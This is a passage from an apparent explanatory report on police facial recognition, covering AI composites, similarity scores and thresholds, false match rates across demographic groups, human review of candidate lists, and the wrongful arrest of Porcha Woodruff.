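|---|---|
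| Description only | 0.6% |
| Description and tiny picture | 1.3% |
| Description and sketch | 53.3% |
| All three | 66.4% |
| All three, with repeated edits | 83.7% |

The first row is an imperfect comparison because it comes from a general image generator that Liu and colleagues had not trained for the task. Even so, words alone were nearly useless, and the sketch accounted for most of the improvement. But a program made each sketch from the true photograph, which no forensic artist has. A program also stood in for the witness, choosing the edits and undoing changes that made the face less like the right one.

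Liu and colleagues then tried the system with eight volunteers, who succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts. The volunteers could see the target's photograph while they worked, so the test measured how well they could steer the software but not how well they could remember a stranger. The four failures involved two of the six targets, and for each of those two the search kept returning the same wrong person. A detective with no photograph of the culprit could mistake the repeated result for confirmation.

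The system also shows its user the closest real face after every round. In a live investigation, a witness would see one probably innocent person after another, each chosen for resemblance and shown without fillers.

A fairer test would have people see a stranger briefly, wait a day or two, and then help make both a drawing and a realistic AI version of the face. Researchers could show both images to people who know the stranger and people who don't, and count the correct and wrong names they give. Until the AI version does better in such a test, police have better reason to publish the drawing, with a note on which features the witness was sure of.

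### A model appeal and a model correction

The appeal below is for a person whom police can place near a crime but cannot connect to it. If footage shows the person committing the act, the second line can describe the act once a second investigator has watched the footage and agreed.

> Police want to speak with the person in these pictures, who was on Mill Street at 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday, May 5, shortly before a shooting. We do not know whether this person was involved. They may be a witness. These are unedited stills from a street camera. Please do not share AI-altered versions. If you know this person, or have video of Mill Street from 3:30 to 4:30 p.m., call [number] or use [official page]. Please do not post names online. If this is you, please call the same number.

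Police should issue a correction as soon as they know of the error. They should post it on every account that carried the original appeal and send it, on the record, to every newsroom that received the appeal. The correction should describe the picture without showing it again, and name the wrongly identified person only if that person agrees. Police should repeat the correction whenever they announce news in the case, since old pictures tend to recirculate then.

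> CORRECTION: On May 6 we posted a picture of a person in a gray hoodie and said they had fired a gun on Mill Street. That was wrong. This person is not a suspect, and we are not looking for them. We have removed the picture. Please delete any copies. We ask newsrooms to remove it from past stories and add this correction. Do not contact or threaten this person. Report any threats to [number]. We are sorry for the harm we caused. We are reviewing how this happened and will publish what we find on [official page].

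## Running a face search and reading its result

Police may run a face search before issuing an appeal, or after one has brought no useful answer. The software can compare one picture with millions of others, but the list it returns can look just as convincing when the culprit is not on it.

### From a picture to a score

The software first locates the face in the probe image, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network, a program that has learned from many labeled photographs, turns the aligned face into a list of numbers called a template or embedding. ArcFace embeddings usually contain 512 numbers. Developers train the network until pictures of one person tend to produce similar numbers and pictures of different people do not. No single number stands for a feature such as the width of the nose, so an analyst cannot tell from the embeddings why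 two faces received a high similarity score.

The software can calculate the gallery's embeddings in advance, then compare each of them with the probe's. Argueta and colleagues used a common measure for this, cosine similarity:

similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, the software multiplies each number in one embedding by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. The embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. If the second embedding were (−0.8, 0.6), the similarity would be 0.

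Other products use different scales, so a score means little until the analyst knows how often photographs of two different people score that high. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives several programs' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Paravision's 2025 program scored them at 0.4118, a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high. NEC's 2014 program gave a higher score, 0.562, but failed to match them because about one in 500 pairs of different people reach that score on its scale. Idemia's 2024 program scored them at 6803.72, also a strong match.

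### Why a search without a threshold always returns somebody

Once the software has scored every face in the gallery, it can return either a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores, which is common in investigations, or only those above a threshold. Grother, who works on face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the false alarm rate of the fixed-number method at 100% when the person is not in the gallery. This method returns the highest-scoring faces even when none of them is the person being searched for.

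A search with a threshold can return nobody, which is a useful result. But an analyst can undo this safeguard by lowering the threshold until a face appears. Grother sketches such a sequence for Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police. A search at a threshold of 45 returns nobody. An optional second search at 42 returns two people, who scored 43.1 and 42.8. The evidence against them has not changed since the first search excluded them.

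### How many strangers will match

Call the false match rate f and the number of faces in the gallery N. If the culprit is not in the gallery and the comparisons are independent, then:

expected number of false matches = N × f

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The second formula holds because each comparison has a chance of 1 − f of avoiding a false match, and the search avoids one altogether only if all N comparisons do. For a gallery of 10 million faces, the results are:

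| False match rate | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |

A false match rate of one in 10,000 may be acceptable for checking one traveler against one passport, but it would produce about 4,900 false matches in each search of Michigan's gallery of 49 million photographs.

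The formulas are only a guide because comparisons are not fully independent. A gallery may hold several pictures of one person, and someone who falsely matches one is more likely to match another. Argueta and colleagues note that accuracy depends mostly on how many people in the gallery belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so adding a million men makes little difference to a search for a woman. Some programs do more than compare N pairs and sort the scores. Grother reports that the chance of a false match with these programs stays roughly constant as the gallery grows, so only a test of the full search can measure it.

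### What the top candidate is worth

Suppose the culprit is in a gallery of 10 million in half of searches, and the software ranks the culprit first in 90% of those searches. In 1,000 searches without a threshold, the top candidate would be the culprit 450 times and somebody else 550 times.

Now suppose police apply a threshold with a false match rate of one in 100 million, and that all 450 correct candidates score above it. Each of the other 550 searches has a 9.5% chance of returning a wrong candidate, which gives about 52 of them. The software now returns a candidate in about 502 searches, and the candidate is correct in 450 of those, or 90%. The other 498 searches return nobody.

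The answer changes a great deal if the culprit is in the gallery less often. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of a police system:

| How often the culprit is in the gallery | Top candidate right, no threshold | Top candidate right, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 90% |
| 20% | 18% | 70% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 33% |

The person being searched for may be in the gallery less than half the time. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, about 2%. Some of the other searches probably missed a person who was in the gallery, so the share of searches where the person was there could be well above 2%.

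The table also shows why a "93 percent match" does not mean a 93% chance that the candidate is the culprit. The 93 may be a cosine similarity of 0.93 written as a percentage, or a point on the vendor's own scale. In the table, candidates who pass the same strict threshold are the culprit anywhere from 33% to 90% of the time, depending on how often the culprit is in the gallery, which the similarity of two faces doesn't measure. This misreading is especially dangerous when the candidate's picture goes into a photo lineup, as Robert Dillon's did before police wrongly arrested him.

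Claims about accuracy can mislead. If "99.99% accurate" means that the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000, a search of 10 million faces will produce about 1,000 false matches.

Researchers have looked for better ways than the score to tell whether the culprit is in the gallery. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) uses the ranks of the top candidate's other gallery pictures. If the candidate is the person in the probe image, those pictures should rank high too, whereas a look-alike may resemble the probe in only one of them. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that agreement on the rank-one identity predicts whether someone is in the gallery more accurately than a score threshold does.

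An analyst can apply the same reasoning without special software. In the Robert Williams search, the absence of his current license photograph from both candidate lists was a warning sign. One program returned no photograph of him at all, but it dated from 2011, according to Merino and colleagues, so that result was weaker evidence than it would have been from a modern program.

### What a stricter threshold costs

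British police run around 25,000 face searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software the police used, made by Cognitec. The testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 pictures.

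When the volunteer was in the gallery and the testers set no threshold, the right picture came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. A threshold of 0.9 lowered that to 91.9%, but at that threshold the software returned no false matches in 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the gallery.

The test produced no false matches in 3,914 searches, but by a common statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 3,914, or 0.08%. The national database is about 100 times larger than the test gallery, so if false matches grew in proportion, the rate there could be as high as 8%. This is a rough ceiling, not an estimate, because the testers searched for the same volunteers repeatedly and false matches may not grow in proportion to database size.

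Police leaders learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for some groups, and ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches producing potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer investigative leads, and the police leaders reversed the change the next month.

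We cannot tell from these figures how many of the lost results were correct. Camera stills usually score lower than the clear photographs in the laboratory's test, so the stricter threshold probably removed more than 8% of the correct matches. But the number of leads is a poor measure of a search, because wrong leads count as successes. Police could have checked a sample of the lost candidates against cases they had since solved, and chosen a threshold on that basis. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although Wilding and Boffey add that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

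### How good the best software is

NIST regularly tests face recognition software that companies submit. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives miss rates of 0.15% for NEC and 0.10% for the Chinese company SenseTime, at a threshold where one search in 1,000 returned a false match. Those results are far better than the figures in the illustration above. If police got the same results in practice and the culprit was in the gallery half the time, a top candidate above the threshold would be right about 99.9% of the time.

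The software has since improved. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its identification errors in visa and border searches by more than 40% since its 2025 submission.

Grother placed his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten programs. They ranked the portrait first, with high scores, even when the probe showed him in full profile or was taken 17 years later, though most or all of the programs failed on a few pictures. The test shows how well software can find someone who is in the gallery, but it does not measure what happens when the person is absent.

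According to Grother, a face search will succeed every time, with some exceptions such as twins, if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the gallery picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the probe image, and the probe's quality problems are limited. Police often cannot meet all five conditions. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present.

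Old gallery photographs are a particular problem for young people. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview program, searching 1.6 million people, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery pictures dated from their early teens, ten years before the search. When software with no threshold misses the right person for this reason, its top result is a stranger.

### Why some groups face more false matches

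A threshold that is strict for one group can be loose for another. When the National Physical Laboratory lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, searches for volunteers who were not in the gallery gave very unequal results:

| Person in the probe image | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

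The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 to 76. The gallery held about equal numbers of men and women from each ethnic group, so overrepresentation in the gallery cannot explain the higher rate for Black women. Computer Weekly reported a similar pattern in the laboratory's test of NEC's live camera software, where lower thresholds produced more false matches and a larger imbalance against Black people.

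A false match harms someone in the gallery, usually a person of the same sex and similar ancestry as the unknown person in the probe image.

Better cameras will not remove this difference. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches come mainly from real similarity between faces and occur even with pristine pictures. A program may give systematically higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group, perhaps because its developers trained it on too few pictures of that group. Missed matches depend much more on photography. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or that points down at a short person, can cause software to miss people who are in the gallery.

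In 2019, NIST found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches often differed by less than a factor of three. Some products still have large gaps. Grother reports that one program returned a false match in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women, compared with about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men at the same threshold.

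Cognitec's false match rate for its worst group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. At the lower rate, searching a gallery of 1,000 such women would still produce five false matches. British police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available. The Home Office has since bought a different program, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups.

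Who gets falsely matched also depends on who is in the gallery and whom police search for. Grother imagines a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software's false match rate is one in 100,000 within the smaller group, one in 10 million within the larger, and zero between people from different groups. If police run 1,000 searches for people from each group, they can expect 200 false matches in the smaller group (1,000 × 20,000 ÷ 100,000) and eight in the larger. If they search for people from the smaller group more often, the gap widens.

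A police force can reduce the problem by choosing software with small differences between groups and setting the threshold for the group with the highest false match rate. It will then miss some correct matches in the other groups.

### What poor images do to a search

Guidance that Merino and colleagues cite recommends 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and more than 64 if conditions are not ideal. Camera stills often have fewer. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) measured what happens as a picture gets worse in one of five ways: contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution.

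The researchers used computer-generated faces so that they could change one fault at a time and rotate thousands of heads by the same angle. For each trial, they drew a gallery of 167 faces that roughly matched the racial makeup of the United States. They used ArcFace, at its recommended threshold, to search the gallery with 167 probe images, 83 of people in the gallery and 84 of people who were not. They repeated the trial 256 times.

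Blur and low resolution caused the largest rise in missed matches. False matches were most common when the probe image was close to its original good quality. They became rarer as most kinds of damage increased, but low contrast and high brightness could also produce many. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that damage lowers the scores of strangers as well as those of true matches, so fewer strangers pass the threshold. They warn that false matches are therefore most likely when investigators have least reason to doubt the image.

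A blurred probe is still unsafe. The experiment used a threshold, so a badly damaged picture often returned nobody. In a search without a threshold, the damage lowers the culprit's score and a stranger can move to the top. Grother also shows that comparing a very small picture of a face, 32 by 24 pixels, with a larger picture of someone else can give a high score, and advises keeping such small pictures out of the software.

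Error rates were higher for women and for Black people, and highest for Black women. As image quality fell, the gaps between groups narrowed for false matches but grew for missed matches. Another program might give different results, and generated faces may vary less than real ones. The gallery was also tiny, so the error rates are a poor guide to a search of millions of faces.

Cuellar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even in the worst conditions they tested, and that police should consider it a useful investigative tool if it is validated and regulated. They cite example false positive rates of 0.0001% for face recognition, 0.1% for fingerprint comparison and 1.01% for firearm comparison, but note that critics have questioned the methods of such studies.

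The comparison makes face searches look more accurate than they are. The 0.0001% figure comes from a NIST test that compared high-quality pictures of faces one pair at a time. At that rate, one in a million, a search of a gallery of 10 million would be expected to return ten false matches. The figure is therefore better evidence for using the software to compare a still with one person whom police already suspect on other grounds than for using it to find a suspect.

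### Editing the probe image

An analyst may be tempted to repair a picture that is too poor to search. Cuellar and colleagues mention a documented case in which a police officer copied facial features from sharp pictures and pasted them onto a low-quality photograph of a suspect before searching. The embedding then represented a face that belonged to no real person, and such a search may return someone who resembles the person whose features were pasted in. Grother describes a related effect in morphs, which are images that blend two people's faces and resemble both.

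Generative enhancement carries the same risk. A high similarity score does not show that the edit is accurate, because the software compares whatever face it receives. Police should not search with images in which facial features have been pasted in, digitally unmasked or generated.

Cropping, rotating or brightening an image can change the similarity scores, even though it adds no facial features. An analyst who brightens a dark still should also search with the original, compare the two lists, and be more doubtful of any candidate who appears only after the edit.

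Searching repeatedly with different edits of a picture also raises the chance of a false match, even if each edit is harmless. Suppose each search has a 9.5% chance of a false match, and an analyst tries five edits. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.905^5, or about 39%. Edits of one picture give related results, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 9.5%. If a report shows only the successful search, its readers can't tell that repeated attempts raised the risk.

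### What a search report should record

A detective who receives only a name and a photograph cannot tell a strong result from the top of an arbitrary list. The report should let another analyst repeat the search and let a defense lawyer find its weak points. It should include:

- The original probe image, the footage it came from, the number of pixels between the eyes, and the analyst's judgment of its quality before the search.
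- Every edit, with the tool used and both versions of the picture.
- The name and version of the software, and when its developer released it.
- The gallery's name, the number of pictures and people in it, and the date of each candidate's photograph.
- The threshold and the number of candidates the analyst asked for, with the false match rate at that threshold, for the relevant demographic group if known.
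- Every search the analyst ran, including those that returned nobody and those with a lower threshold.
- The complete candidate list with ranks and scores, the positions of any other pictures of the chosen person, and the results from any second program.
- The name of the person who chose the lead, and the reasons for the choice.

The first page should explain the result in words that a detective cannot mistake for an identification. For a search without a threshold, it could read:

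> The software returned the 20 most similar faces in a gallery of 10 million. It would have returned 20 faces even if the person in the picture were not in the gallery. The score measures how similar two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. This result is only an investigative lead and is not grounds for an arrest.

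## Having a person check the software's candidates

After a face search, someone has to decide whether any face on the candidate list belongs to the person in the probe image. Merino and colleagues report that the Major Cities Chiefs Association, a group of big-city police chiefs, suggests this manual review is "arguably the most important" step.

A reviewer can notice details that the software may ignore, such as a scar or a tattoo, and can reject every face on the list, which a search without a threshold never does. How well this works depends on choices the agency makes in advance: whether to use a trained examiner or a detective, whether to use one reviewer or two, whether to show reviewers the software's scores, and whether to have them compare faces feature by feature or at a glance.

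### How often people catch a false match

The US Department of Homeland Security paid for a large test of this safeguard, which Edakoth and colleagues published in 2026. They had four commercial face recognition programs compare 2,290 clear, front-facing portraits of 2,087 people, leaving out comparisons between twins. The programs were about equally accurate. The researchers then looked for pairs of different people that each program would wrongly match.

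They sorted these pairs by the strictest threshold each could pass. Pairs in the loosest group matched at a false match rate of one in 1,000 but not at one in 10,000. Pairs in the strictest group matched at one in 100,000 but not at one in a million. From each group, the researchers took the three pairs that the program scored as most alike, so reviewers faced the hardest examples.

The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs of faces from one program, nine of different people and three of the same person, and rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" the people were different to "absolutely certain" they were the same. They had no time limit and did not see the software's answer. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different". The middle group's figure below follows from the paper's other statistics.

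| Pairs shown | Software's false match rate | Reviewers who accepted the pair as one person |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, loosest group | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| Different people, middle group | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% |
| Different people, strictest group | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 21% |
| Same person | Above all these thresholds | 67% |

Reviewers therefore caught most false matches, but they also turned down a third of the correct ones. Psychologists combine the two results in a measure called sensitivity, or d′:

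d′ = z(share of same-person pairs accepted) − z(share of different-person pairs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. Reviewers' d′ was 0.44 − (−1.37) = 1.81 in the loosest group and about 1.24 in the strictest.

The paper's discussion section says that detection of false matches "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting, but by its own figures, detection fell from about 91% to 79%. Misses more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%.

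Some programs' mistakes were also easier for reviewers to spot. In the strictest group, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two programs, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth (calculated from the paper's sensitivity figures). Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies consider this difference when they buy software. The idea is sensible, but each program contributed only three pairs to each group, so one pair of exceptional look-alikes could explain much of the gap.

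Police reviewers face a harder task than the volunteers did in several ways. Their probe images are usually worse, their galleries contain closer look-alikes, and they have to search a list instead of judging one pair, but they may have training. The high proportion of different-person pairs may also have made the volunteers more inclined to answer "different".

### Why better software leaves harder errors

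A strict threshold removes the false matches that a person could easily have spotted. The remaining false matches are between people who look very much alike, so the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch, but they are harder to spot.

Loosening the threshold would still let more false matches past reviewers. In 10 million comparisons between strangers, a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them would let 850 through. At one in 100,000, there are 100 false matches, and reviewers who accept 21% would let 21 through. The stricter setting is much safer overall, even though a reviewer's approval of any one candidate is weaker evidence of a correct match.

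Better software can have the same effect on candidate lists. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared lists from older and newer programs. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, the newer programs listed more confusing look-alikes. Reviewers using those lists chose the right person less often when that person was listed, and wrongly chose somebody more often when the person was not.

### Reviewing a whole list

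An older Australian experiment shows that candidate lists were hard to check even before the newer programs. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes a search of more than a million passport photographs, after which people were shown the eight closest faces for each probe. Half of the lists included an earlier photograph of the right person. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or decide that the person was absent.

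Untrained participants were right 47.6% of the time. Passport staff who checked the software's candidate lists as part of their daily work did about the same, at 48.1%, and their years in the job made no difference. Seven specialist examiners reached 69.1%. They missed the right person about as often as the other groups did, but were much less likely to pick a wrong one. A third of the probe photos showed children, whose faces change quickly, and the software is now old, so these rates are not a good estimate of accuracy in a police search today.

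Reviewers make more errors when the list of candidates is longer. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that with 100 candidates, both novices and experienced reviewers made more false identifications and found the right person less often. Correct answers tended to come quickly, while reviewers who had searched without success often guessed.

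The lists in the Robert Williams case were longer still, with 243 candidates each. With good modern software and clear pictures, a short list would probably miss few correct matches, because the right person, if in the database, usually ranks at or near the top. An analyst who reaches the end of a short list without a match should record "none" instead of starting again or asking for more faces.

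### Choosing and training reviewers

The best evidence for using specialist reviewers comes from tests on single pairs of faces. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a study by Phillips and colleagues in which students got more than 30% of difficult pairs wrong, while professional groups averaged under 10%. Nine of the 87 professionals got the highest possible score. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) reports that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams both did better than a comparison group on pairs in which one face wore a mask.

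Checking faces for a living does not necessarily make someone accurate at it. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. Some officers were very accurate, but experience and training did not explain why.

Researchers don't know how much of the examiners' advantage comes from training, because people who are naturally good at comparing faces may be more likely to take up the work and stay in it. Some police forces choose reviewers for natural ability instead. Nautilus' *Human super recognizers see faces better than AI* reports that forces in London, Berlin and Queensland have assembled teams of super-recognizers.

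Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe the benefits of training as small and inconsistent. Many American users have no training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 government report in which only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

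An agency should test its reviewers, whatever certificates they hold. It can mix cases with known answers into their normal work, including candidate lists that don't include the right person, and tell them afterward how they did. Reviewers need regular feedback because in real cases they may never learn whether the candidate they chose was innocent.

Examiners learn to compare facial features one by one, such as the ears, nostrils and lines around the mouth, instead of relying on an overall impression. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which directing untrained people to particular features made them more accurate. But a list of similarities can make a weak match look strong. The analyst in the Williams search noted several shared features, but any face that software has picked for its likeness will have some. A reviewer should look just as hard for differences, and decide whether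 age, lighting or camera angle could explain each one. A clear difference in ear shape can rule a person out, even though sharing a common ear shape is weak evidence of identity.

### When the picture is too poor to review

People lose the ability to compare faces at resolutions where software can still do it. Merino and colleagues had their volunteers and ArcFace judge the same 320 pairs:

| Pixels between the pupils in the poorer picture | People right | ArcFace right |
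|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 96.9% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 26.6% |

At 10 pixels, volunteers accepted only 44% of the pairs that showed the same man and rejected 57.4% of those that showed two different men. A reviewer this unreliable cannot correct the software and may reject a correct match. At 5 pixels, the volunteers scored worse than chance, apparently because the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. The volunteers' measured certainty was still 70.7%.

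The researchers made these pictures by shrinking clear mugshots. Footage with the same number of pixels may also have blur, shadow and a steep camera angle, so both people and software could do worse with it.

Expertise does not solve this problem. In an earlier study by Norell and colleagues, described by Merino and colleagues, 17 forensic experts compared studio portraits with surveillance pictures. Their accuracy fell from 94–99% with the best pictures to 45–54% with the worst. An examiner should be free to report that a picture is too poor for comparison, and should decide this before seeing any candidates, because a candidate's resemblance can make the picture seem better than it is.

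### Whether to show the software's answer

Most tests of this question use pairs of faces and software that is right more than 90% of the time. Seeing the software's answer helps people on average. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, it raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. But the simulated software alone scored 92.3%, so people overruled many of its correct answers and accepted some of its mistakes.

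Participants were easier to sway when they were unsure. When the software was wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time if their first answer had been a guess and 6.7% of the time if they had felt certain.

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, found the same weakness across five experiments. In one, they had the software give wrong answers on pairs of faces that at least 89% of people could judge correctly without help. Participants who saw the wrong answers still often failed to correct them.

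Giving reviewers more information about the software's answer does not seem to solve this. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 75 people either a plain "match" or "mismatch", or the same answer with a similarity score. Adding the score raised accuracy by about one percentage point overall and did not help when the software was wrong. Accuracy was about 29 points lower in those cases than when the software was right. Warnings may not be enough either. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people followed the software's labels even after being told to ignore them.

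These results overstate how much the software's influence would help in many police searches. If the culprit is seldom in the gallery and the search has no threshold, the top candidate is usually the wrong person, so a reviewer who defers to the ranking will usually be wrong too.

Stewart and Kukucka tested lists on which every candidate was wrong. Their 149 participants compared three faces with a picture of a robber. The researchers had randomly assigned the faces scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated likeness on a seven-point scale, giving the face with the highest score an average of 4.21 and the face with the lowest score 3.20. But the scores did not affect whom they chose; of the participants who picked someone, about a third chose the face with each score.

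Random information about the candidates' pasts had a clearer effect. In a second task, one man supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison during the robbery, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the participants who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with the convictions and 22.6% chose the Coast Guard veteran. The two tasks used faces of different races, so the experiment cannot show that a criminal record sways reviewers more than a score does. Most participants also did badly on the attention check, which may have weakened both effects.

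Other reviewers' opinions can have a similar influence. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports a 2025 experiment in which seeing the decision of a fictional super-recognizer swayed participants' own decisions. Participants with better face recognition skills were no less susceptible.

### A review procedure

The experiments support this procedure, though none tested all of it on police searches. The reviewer first studies the probe image alone, decides whether it is good enough, and writes down any distinctive features. A colleague then prepares a short candidate list in random order, without names, scores, ranks or criminal records. The order is random because, in a study that Stewart and Kukucka cite, fingerprint examiners more often declared a match with whichever print the researchers had put at the top.

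The reviewer looks at the candidates one at a time, after a reminder that the right person may not be among them. The reviewer must be able to answer "none" or "cannot tell." Once the reviewer has recorded a decision, a colleague can reveal the software's score. Any later change goes into the record beside the first answer.

Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding faces to the candidate list of people who could not have committed the crime, such as look-alikes who had died before it happened. A reviewer who chooses one has certainly made a mistake. Without such faces, an error may go unnoticed until an innocent person offers an alibi. The idea still needs testing, because the added faces would be too easy to reject if they looked less like the culprit than the real candidates do.

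A second examiner should repeat the review without knowing whom the first one chose, or whether the first chose anyone. A second examiner who receives only the chosen photograph can tell which answer is expected. Studies have repeatedly found that combining independent judgments is more accurate than relying on one person, but Merino and colleagues found no sign that police do this. When two examiners disagree, the agency should report the result as inconclusive instead of looking for a third who will agree.

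The evidence is strongest for using reviewers with proven ability, keeping lists short and refusing very poor pictures. There is good reason to hide other people's opinions and candidates' criminal records from reviewers. The case for hiding scores is weaker, because scores changed how alike the faces seemed but not whom people chose. Still, hiding them until the reviewer has decided has almost no downside.

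### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Even a careful review leaves many wrong candidates if the search produced mostly wrong ones. In the earlier example of searches without a threshold, if the culprit is in the gallery 5% of the time, the top candidate is right in 45 of 1,000 searches and wrong in 955. If reviewers accept 67% of the right candidates and 21% of the wrong ones, as in the strictest group of Edakoth and colleagues' test, they will approve about 30 culprits and 201 innocent people, so only 13% of the approved candidates will be right.

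| How often the culprit is in the gallery | Top candidate right before review | Approved candidate right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 72% |
| 20% | 18% | 41% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 13% |

These figures are illustrative. A skilled examiner would do better, but even one who accepted 90% of the right candidates and 5% of the wrong ones would be right in only 46% of approvals in the last row.

A second examiner would help, but less than an independent check, because both examiners judge the same resemblance. If an innocent man has the culprit's eyes, jaw and hairline, a better examiner may only describe the likeness more precisely. A record of him clocking in at work across town during the robbery could clear him, but comparing the two pictures would not reveal it. The case file should therefore list the examiner's review as part of the face search, so that a detective does not count the software's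 match and the review as two separate pieces of evidence.

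## Showing the candidate to a witness

When a reviewer approves a candidate, detectives may put that person's picture into a photo lineup and show it to someone who saw the crime. Argueta and colleagues list nine people, including Robert Dillon, whom police wrongly arrested after a face search led to a lineup and a witness picked them. A witness's pick seems to add new evidence because the witness remembers a real person, while the software only compared pictures. Court records describe nearly every step in the case of Porcha Woodruff, another of the nine.

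### Porcha Woodruff's lineup

On the evening of January 29, 2023, a man told Detroit police that someone had taken his car at gunpoint. He said he had spent hours that day with a woman he had just met, and that when he dropped her off beside a black Tahoe, a man got out of it and robbed him. He also said that he had drunk liquor with the woman and passed out, and that she might have drugged him. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), which ended Woodruff's lawsuit against the lead investigator, describes what happened next.

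The day after the robbery, a camera at a gas station recorded a woman returning the victim's phone. Officer LaShauntia Oliver, who led the investigation, thought the woman fit the victim's description of his companion and sent stills for a face search. The woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Woodruff, adds that the woman was looking to one side. The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff as the lead, an analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The court found no evidence of how the investigator had eliminated the other 72.

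On February 3, the victim viewed six photographs with Oliver present. Another detective had selected them, using a 2015 mugshot of Woodruff instead of the 2019 picture the search had returned. The victim picked Woodruff and said he was relying on the hours he had spent with the woman. Oliver testified that she asked him, "are you sure this is the person," and that he said yes.

Oliver requested an arrest warrant the next day. On February 16, officers arrested Woodruff at home while she was getting her children ready for school, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. She was eight months pregnant. Oliver realized as soon as she saw Woodruff that they had the wrong person, since neither the victim's description nor the footage suggested a pregnant woman. Woodruff still spent about 10 hours in jail, where she had contractions,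 and the charges remained in place until March 7.

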